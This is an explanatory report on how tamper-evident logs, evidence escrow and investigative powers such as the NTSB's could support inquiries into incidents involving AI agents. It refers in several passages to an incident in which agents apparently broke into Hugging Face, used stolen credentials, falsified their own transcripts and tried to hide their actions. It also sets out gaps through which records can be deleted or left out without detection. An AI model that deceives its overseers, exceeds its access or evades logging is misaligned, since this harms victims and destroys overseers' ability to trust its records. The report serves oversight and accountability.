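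Another problem was that the old logs issued a receipt immediately and promised to add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. Several important logs broke this promise. The newer format solves both problems:

| | Older logs | Newer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Database | Plain files of up to 256 certificates or hashes each |
| Proofs | The server computes each one on request | Readers compute them from the files |
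| Receipt | Before the certificate is in the tree | After the certificate is in the tree |

Chrome began taking applications from a newer kind of log in April 2025, but at first every certificate still needed a receipt from the older kind. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this condition in November 2025, and Chrome's policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its old logs that month and scheduled them to shut down on 28 February 2026. It now runs only the newer kind, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

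A log of AI agents' actions would probably need the same efficiency measures, because an agent can make hundreds of calls in an hour, while a certificate is usually valid for weeks or months.

### SCITT, a log for any signed statement

In June 2026 the IETF, which develops internet standards, published a general version of CT called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) as a Proposed Standard. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues designed it mainly for statements about software, such as a list of a program's components (*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, 2025). But a log's operator doesn't need to understand a statement to record it, so companies could also use SCITT to record agents' actions.

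In the hiring example, the records company could sign a statement that search 5530 returned a certain conviction and send it to a log. The log's operator would check the signature and its own published admission rules, add the statement and return a receipt. Unlike a certificate log's receipt, this one must be able to include an inclusion proof. A sample proof in the standard is for the last of eight entries and contains three hashes. Anyone with the operator's public key can check the receipt without contacting the operator.

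SCITT statements can also carry a join key. Each statement names its issuer and its subject, and different issuers can agree to use the same subject identifier. If all four hiring companies used one identifier for the applicant's case, an investigator could find all their statements at once. The standard does not specify this identifier, so the companies would have to agree on one, and sharing it in a public log would reveal that they work together.

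*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026), which specifies how software should communicate with such a log, was still a draft in May 2026. Until it is final, two SCITT logs may need different client software.

### Halo-record

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a working open-source program by Brian Kuan that runs inside an agent and records its tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. The program stores hashes and redacted summaries of a call's inputs, not the inputs themselves. It can also import OpenTelemetry spans and records from MCP servers, so a company can use it with its existing tracing.

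Anyone with the file can check the chain. Because the company that runs the agent could still rewrite it, a witness outside the company regularly saves the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose the witness saves both at 10:00, when there are 1,200 records, and again at 11:00:

| What the company does | Does the witness's copy expose it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes record 1,150 at 10:30 and recomputes the chain | Yes, because the hash of the first 1,200 records has changed |
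| Deletes record 1,230 at 10:40, ten minutes after writing it | No, because the witness has not yet saved a later hash |
| Never records an action | No |

More frequent checks would shorten the period in which the company can delete records unnoticed, but would not reveal actions that it never recorded.

Kuan says companies adopt the tool because "it closes deals" with customers who would not accept ordinary logs as evidence. He also expects pressure from insurers and from AIUC-1, a standard that requires tamper-evident logs for AI systems. But he says most current users are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He hopes to sell a witness service, so he stands to gain from demand for one.

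Mih (2026) proposes a similar arrangement that would work with SCITT. Each operator would keep its own Merkle tree and send signed summaries to outside witnesses. Entries could include hashes of other companies' signed records. The screening company could thus log the records company's signed answer, and neither could later claim that the answer had been different. The proposal is an individual's draft, not an IETF standard.

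### Publishing the hash first and the record later

Companies can't put applicants' criminal records in a public log. The SCITT standard lets them sign and register a hash of a sensitive record while keeping the record itself private. If a company later reveals the record, an investigator can check it against the hash.

A plain hash is not always enough to hide a record. If someone knows the applicant's name and the record's format, and only the birth date is missing, they can hash a version for each of the roughly 29,200 dates in the past 80 years and see which one matches. A computer would do this almost instantly. The company can prevent it by adding a long random number, *r*, to the record, *m*, and publishing only the combined hash:

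*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

If *r* is 16 random bytes, like a W3C trace-id, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each date.

Suppose the screening company publishes *c* on 10 January, the day of the rejection, and the applicant complains in August. The company then gives *r*, *m* and the inclusion proof to an investigator. The investigator recomputes *c*, follows the proof to the root, and confirms that witnesses signed that root in January, so the company can't have written the record after the complaint.

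If the company has deleted the record, nobody can recover it from the hash. The investigator would know only that a record had existed, unless the company had left a sealed copy with a third party. Even a log of hashes may show outsiders how many records a company registers and when.

### What a log can prove

| Claim | Does the log prove it? |
|---|---|
| The record existed by the time witnesses signed the root | Yes, if the witnesses are honest |
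| Nobody has changed the record since | Yes |
| The company wrote the record after a certain time | Only if the record includes something that did not exist earlier, such as the log's latest root |
| The events happened in the order of the entries | No, because a company can register records late or out of order |
| The record is true | No |
| The company recorded everything | No |

According to the IETF's standard, "registering a Statement only proves it was produced by an Issuer", not that it is true. The wrong conviction would pass every check, and so would the entries that OpenAI's agents falsified in their own transcripts, if OpenAI had logged them. The records company could later register a correction, and both versions would remain visible.

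Outsiders would also have more trouble finding errors than they do with certificates. Google can search certificate logs for google.com because certificates are public, but an applicant can't search a list of hashes for her own name. One compromise would be to publish the name of the company that receives each call. The records company could then check for logged calls that it never received, and for calls it received that the screening company never logged. However, this would also make public who does business with whom.

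### Who could refuse an unlogged action?

A false certificate is of little use until a browser accepts it, so browsers give people a reason to log certificates by refusing unlogged ones. An agent's action, such as deleting a file, takes effect whether or not anyone logs it. A log of actions is therefore likely to be complete only where somebody refuses unlogged actions.

A tool server could play this part. The criminal-records search might work as follows:

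1. The screening company's software combines the call with a random number, registers the hash and gets a receipt.
2. It sends the call, the random number and the receipt to the records company, perhaps in MCP's `_meta` field.
3. The records company's server recomputes the hash and checks the receipt. It runs the search only if both are in order.

This follows the IETF's advice that people who rely on signed statements should accept them only with a receipt from a log they trust. But every call would have to wait for its receipt. Chrome allows the newer certificate logs up to a minute to add an entry, which would be far too slow for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. A log for agents could issue receipts immediately and add the entries later, but this would bring back a problem that the newer certificate logs eliminated, in which logs failed to add entries they had promised to add.

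The employer could similarly refuse a ranking that came without a receipt. The last step has no one to enforce this requirement, because the rejection goes to the applicant, who can hardly refuse it.

A small records company that demanded receipts might also lose customers to a competitor that did not. Chrome could impose its rule because every certificate authority needs its certificates to work for Chrome's users. Card companies may have similar power over shops and payment agents. Under AP2, a shop already checks an agent's signed mandate before completing a purchase. Large cloud companies could set conditions for the tool servers they host.

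Hugging Face would have had a harder choice in July 2026 because it serves the general public and could not have demanded receipts from every visitor. If it had demanded them only from registered agents, OpenAI's agents could have avoided the rule by using people's stolen credentials, which they did even without such a rule.

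## How investigators get access to confidential records held by several parties

A public log can show that a company has not changed a record since registering it, but investigators still have to persuade or force the company to let them read it. Investigators looking into the applicant's rejection would have to do this at four companies, each with customers and trade secrets to protect. US aviation investigators regularly face the same problem, because an airline, a manufacturer and an air traffic service may each hold part of the evidence, and any of them may be at fault.

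### Parties to an investigation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and takes on roughly 2,500 cases a year, some 2,000 of them in aviation. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency handles this caseload by bringing in other organizations as "parties". Parties supply technical expertise the agency may not have (NTSB, 2024).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, is a party to every aviation investigation by law. The NTSB chooses the others. An investigation then works like this:

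1. The NTSB and the parties' experts gather evidence in groups, each led by an NTSB chair.
2. The chair writes a factual report, and the parties in the group check it for accuracy.
3. The NTSB puts the factual reports in a public file.
4. Parties may propose causes and recommendations, which also go into the public file, but they take no part in the NTSB's analysis or in writing the final report.
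5. The agency's five board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting, where the parties may not address them.

Under the investigation rules of the NTSB (2022), the agency can demand records and testimony by subpoena, and a federal court can enforce the demand. Investigators can enter the accident site, copy or take away records, and decide how to test the evidence. The aircraft's operator must preserve its records, including internal memos about the accident. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must give the NTSB its findings.

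The NTSB may also show one party's confidential information to the other parties during the investigation. An airline's engineers can therefore compare their data with a manufacturer's, even if neither company would have sent its records to the other.

A party that withholds information can lose its status. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to its investigative information after the company talked to reporters about an open case, in which a panel called a door plug had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet. The case also showed that a subpoena can obtain only records that exist, because Boeing's workers had removed and refitted the plug without recording the removal.

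### Protecting recordings and limiting lawsuits

US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board to release cockpit voice recordings, because pilots would have good reason to oppose the recorders if anyone could broadcast their last words. The agency publishes only the parts of the transcript that are relevant to the accident, and only at a public hearing or once most of the factual reports are public. A judge in a lawsuit can allow access to more if a fair trial requires it, but must restrict who may see or hear the material.

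Another law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The bar covers the agency's conclusions, including the probable cause. Claimants can still use the investigators' factual reports and demand evidence directly from the companies. The law therefore makes it less risky for a company to be frank with investigators, but some risk remains because claimants may learn from a factual report what to ask for.

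Companies get less protection for trade secrets. The NTSB can publish confidential commercial information if doing so is necessary to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or the probable cause. It must give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to comment, but the NTSB alone decides whether to publish.

### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a passenger jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. PSA's jet and the Army's helicopter each carried recorders, and the FAA had the radar data and the tower's radio recordings. All three organizations became parties to the investigation.

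At first the records disagreed about the helicopter's altitude. It was on a route with a maximum altitude of 200 feet.

| Source | Helicopter's altitude at or near the collision |
|---|---|
| The tower's radar display | 200 feet |
| Data from the FAA's regional radar center, rounded to the nearest 100 feet | 300 feet |
| The radio altimeter reading on the helicopter's own recorder | 278 feet |

The second and third figures agree, allowing for rounding, so the helicopter was too high. The crew may not have known this. The NTSB later tested three similar helicopters from the same battalion and found that the altimeters pilots rely on could read 80 to 130 feet too low.

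The recorders also changed how investigators understood the tower's radio recording. Shortly before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's recorder showed that its crew had pressed their own transmit button for 0.8 seconds during this message and had probably missed the words "pass behind the". Anyone with only the tower's recording would have assumed that the crew heard the full instruction. Investigators needed both recordings, aligned in time, to see that the message had not fully arrived.

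### Should parties help investigate themselves?

Critics of the party system object that it lets companies with a lot to lose help establish the facts. A manufacturer's engineers may understand a broken part better than anyone, but their employer could owe large sums if the part caused the accident. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, warned of this conflict of interest in the late 1990s and recommended that the NTSB use more independent experts. The victims' side has no equivalent role, because people who represent claimants are not allowed to serve for a party.

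Defenders reply that the parties check one another. An airline has good reason to point out mistakes in the manufacturer's account, and vice versa. They add that no party writes the conclusions. In January 2026 the NTSB put the FAA's decisions at the center of the probable cause of the Potomac collision, even though the FAA is always a party to its investigations. It found that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on data about the danger.

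This reply is convincing when the parties have opposing interests. It is weaker when they all benefit from the same explanation, such as an error by a pilot who has died, or when only one party understands the technology. The latter is likely with AI, because outsiders often know little about how a developer trained its model. In the July 2026 break-in, however, Hugging Face had its own logs and strong reasons to challenge OpenAI's account.

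### An inquiry that relied on goodwill

The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, with members from government and private companies. The US government modelled the board on the National Transportation Safety Board but gave it no subpoena power, so organizations could refuse to answer its questions.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, but many organizations cooperated anyway. For its review of how hackers linked to China had read US officials' email in 2023, the board got information from 20 organizations and experts. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens. Microsoft cooperated, although the board later called its security culture inadequate and the intrusion preventable. The board also pressed Microsoft about a public statement that probably overstated what the company knew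 about how the hackers got the key. Microsoft corrected the statement in March 2024, six months after publishing it.

The State Department had discovered the intrusion through detailed email logs that it paid extra for. Customers without these logs found it much harder to tell whether the hackers had read their email. As with the door plug, investigators could only get a record if somebody had made it.

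Microsoft had strong reasons to help, since the US government was both a major customer and a victim. A small tool provider with no government contracts might have declined. Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against US telephone companies. They never published a report on it. The NTSB is harder to abolish because it exists by statute.

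### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research also needed an invitation to examine the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered the agents' instructions, reasoning, cooperation and attempts at concealment, but not the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

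OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded agents' use of unauthorized message boards between May and 26 June, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The investigators' first visit to OpenAI lasted two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and supplied many more transcripts. Nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had to take the company's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. All their records came from OpenAI, so they could not match a transcript against Hugging Face's internal logs.

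OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. By contrast, the NTSB decides which passages of a cockpit recording the public needs to read.

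The investigators accepted no payment, but they acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more credible, but any investigator who needs the company's permission to return would face the same problem. The NTSB needs the parties' expertise but can investigate without being invited.

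Before the inquiry began, METR had set out what a thorough investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The inquiry provided some of it:

| What METR wanted | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
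| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were out of scope |

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The items on its list would help investigators explain why a model misbehaved, but to trace an action they would also need records from the organizations the agent affected.

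### Evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting outside evaluators in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR because the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and could use internal tools. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

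In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning that depends on it.

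OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The fullest public account of the terms is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes a six-week project due to start in early December:

- Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts.
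- They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. Transluce may publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.
- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

Under the fourth condition, Transluce could not have published findings about the research model that powered most of the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

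OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that level of access. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of his promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

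Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, and Apollo soon used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project. Outside researchers said the narrower scope might prevent a definite finding. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable for a security hole, but it could also delay a warning to other companies affected by the same agents.

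These projects assess a company's models and safeguards, and are not designed to reconstruct an incident across several companies. The nearest precedent for sharing confidential material more widely is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models. The four competitors evidently trusted the same outside body, but METR was comparing their risks and did not need to match one company's log entries to another's.

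### What investigators of agent incidents need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw up a more specific list of records. They start from three kinds of cause: the way developers built the system, the circumstances in which it ran, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. They then work out which records would help an investigator to test each explanation. For the applicant's case, the list might look like this:

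| Category | What an investigator would request | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The screening AI's instructions, inputs, reasoning and outputs, with times and identifiers | Whether the AI noticed that the match was only by name and birth date |
| System documentation and access | The exact model version, its settings, recent changes and a way to rerun it | Whether an update had made the AI treat weak matches as certain |
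| Tool information | The search tool's version, instructions, errors and state before and after the call | Whether the tool had warned that the match was uncertain |

Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report include less sensitive items, such as the model version. Developers and deployers would keep the rest and release it to investigators on request. For serious enough incidents, the researchers suggest giving investigators secure access to the model itself, possibly on the developer's premises.

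One recommendation is to keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. Agents that handle money or other sensitive matters might justify longer periods from the start. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Under such an agreement, the AI company would have no logs to give investigators, though the customer might have kept its own.

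The proposal relies mainly on developers and deployers for records, including records about tools. This works when a developer runs the tool. In the hiring example, investigators would also need to ask the records company the same questions, because it runs the search tool.

Ezell and colleagues also list reasons why companies might not cooperate. Privacy rules and confidentiality agreements limit what they can share, and unclear liability may discourage them from documenting incidents. No secure system exists for sharing detailed incident data between organizations, and regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it. The bar on using NTSB reports in lawsuits addresses the fear of liability, and the party system addresses the lack of expertise. In July 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* still described the analysis of AI incidents as at an early stage.

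### Sealed copies and split keys

Even an investigator with full legal powers may find that a company has already deleted its logs. Escrow offers some protection against this. A company deposits sealed copies of its records with a third party, who may open them only under agreed conditions.

Companies that run internet domains such as .shop already deposit data about their customers' registrations with an approved escrow agent every day. Their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, require this. If one of these companies fails, ICANN can have the data released so that another company can take over.

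The hiring companies could encrypt each day's logs before depositing them with an escrow agent. The conditions for opening them might be a court order, a regulator's request or a complaint that an independent panel has accepted. Deciding who should hold the key is harder, because the screening company could refuse to open the logs if it held the key, while giving it to the escrow agent would let a dishonest employee there read everything.

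Splitting the key avoids both problems. In the simplest version, two holders each have a part and must combine them to read the records. The US government used this method in the 1990s for the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the police decrypt them with a warrant. Two agencies each held half of every chip's key. Critics distrusted the arrangement, partly because both agencies belonged to the government. Losing either part of a two-part key also makes the records unreadable.

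The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. Suppose the key is 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The company picks a random number, here 77, and calculates a share for each holder *x*:

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 77*x*, keeping only the remainder after division by 101

| Holder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 + 77 = 119 | 18 |
| 2 | 42 + 154 = 196 | 95 |
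| 3 | 42 + 231 = 273 | 71 |

Holders 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find the random number: 95 − 18 = 77. They then subtract it from the first share, 18 − 77 = −59, and add 101 to get 42. Holder 1 alone learns nothing, because every key from 0 to 100 would produce the share 18 with some choice of random number. Real keys are far larger. If opening the records should take *k* holders, the company uses *k* − 1 random numbers:

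*f*(*x*) = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number *p*

Here *S* is the key to the logs. The screening company could split it into five shares, keep one, and give one each to a regulator, a court, an evaluator and an applicants' organization. Any three shares would recover the key. The company could not block access alone, and no two holders could read the logs without a third. The logs would still be readable if two shares were lost.

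The company should use a new key for each day or each case, because anyone who recovers a key can read everything encrypted with it. Escrow doesn't guarantee that the deposit is complete or true. The agent can't read the encrypted files, so a company could deposit meaningless data unless someone occasionally opened a sample. The deposits would also create another copy of applicants' criminal records that would need protection, and data protection law would limit how long the agent could keep them.

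No AI company appears to have put its agents' logs into a scheme like this. OpenAI encrypted the research model after the attack, but it did so for itself. An oversight committee will receive Transluce's full findings, which are separate from the underlying logs, but that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Which powers exist today

Aviation investigators have most of the powers that an inquiry across several AI operators would need:

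| Power | US aviation | AI incidents, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand records from every operator involved | Yes, by subpoena | No specialist investigator with this power; courts and police can demand records in their own cases |
| Stop operators from deleting records | Yes, from the time of the accident | Mainly through court orders; EU authorities will have some powers over high-risk systems |
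| Show one company's confidential records to another | Yes, among the parties | Only if the companies agree |
| Test or rerun the system | Yes, with exclusive control over testing | Only on terms the developer accepts |
| Publish important evidence over a company's objection | Yes, after notice | Not under the published evaluator agreements |
| Keep conclusions out of damages suits | Yes | No equivalent for AI inquiries |

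The police can already demand records from several companies, and Hugging Face informed law enforcement before it knew whose agents had broken in. But criminal investigators look for an offence and may never publish what they learn. A safety inquiry might also have to wait if the incident could be a crime. Even the NTSB, which normally has priority over other federal agencies, can lose that priority when officials suspect a criminal act.

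National borders are another obstacle. Under an international convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered and built, and where its operator is based, may take part. No such convention exists for AI. When OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, the portal's logs and the company that held the agent's transcripts were in different countries.

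Companies could create some of these powers by contract. The employer could require the screening company to preserve its logs after a complaint and open them to an independent investigator, and the screening company could require the same of the records company. Each supplier would owe these duties to its own customer, but the applicant, who would have no contract with any of the companies, would need the employer to start the process.
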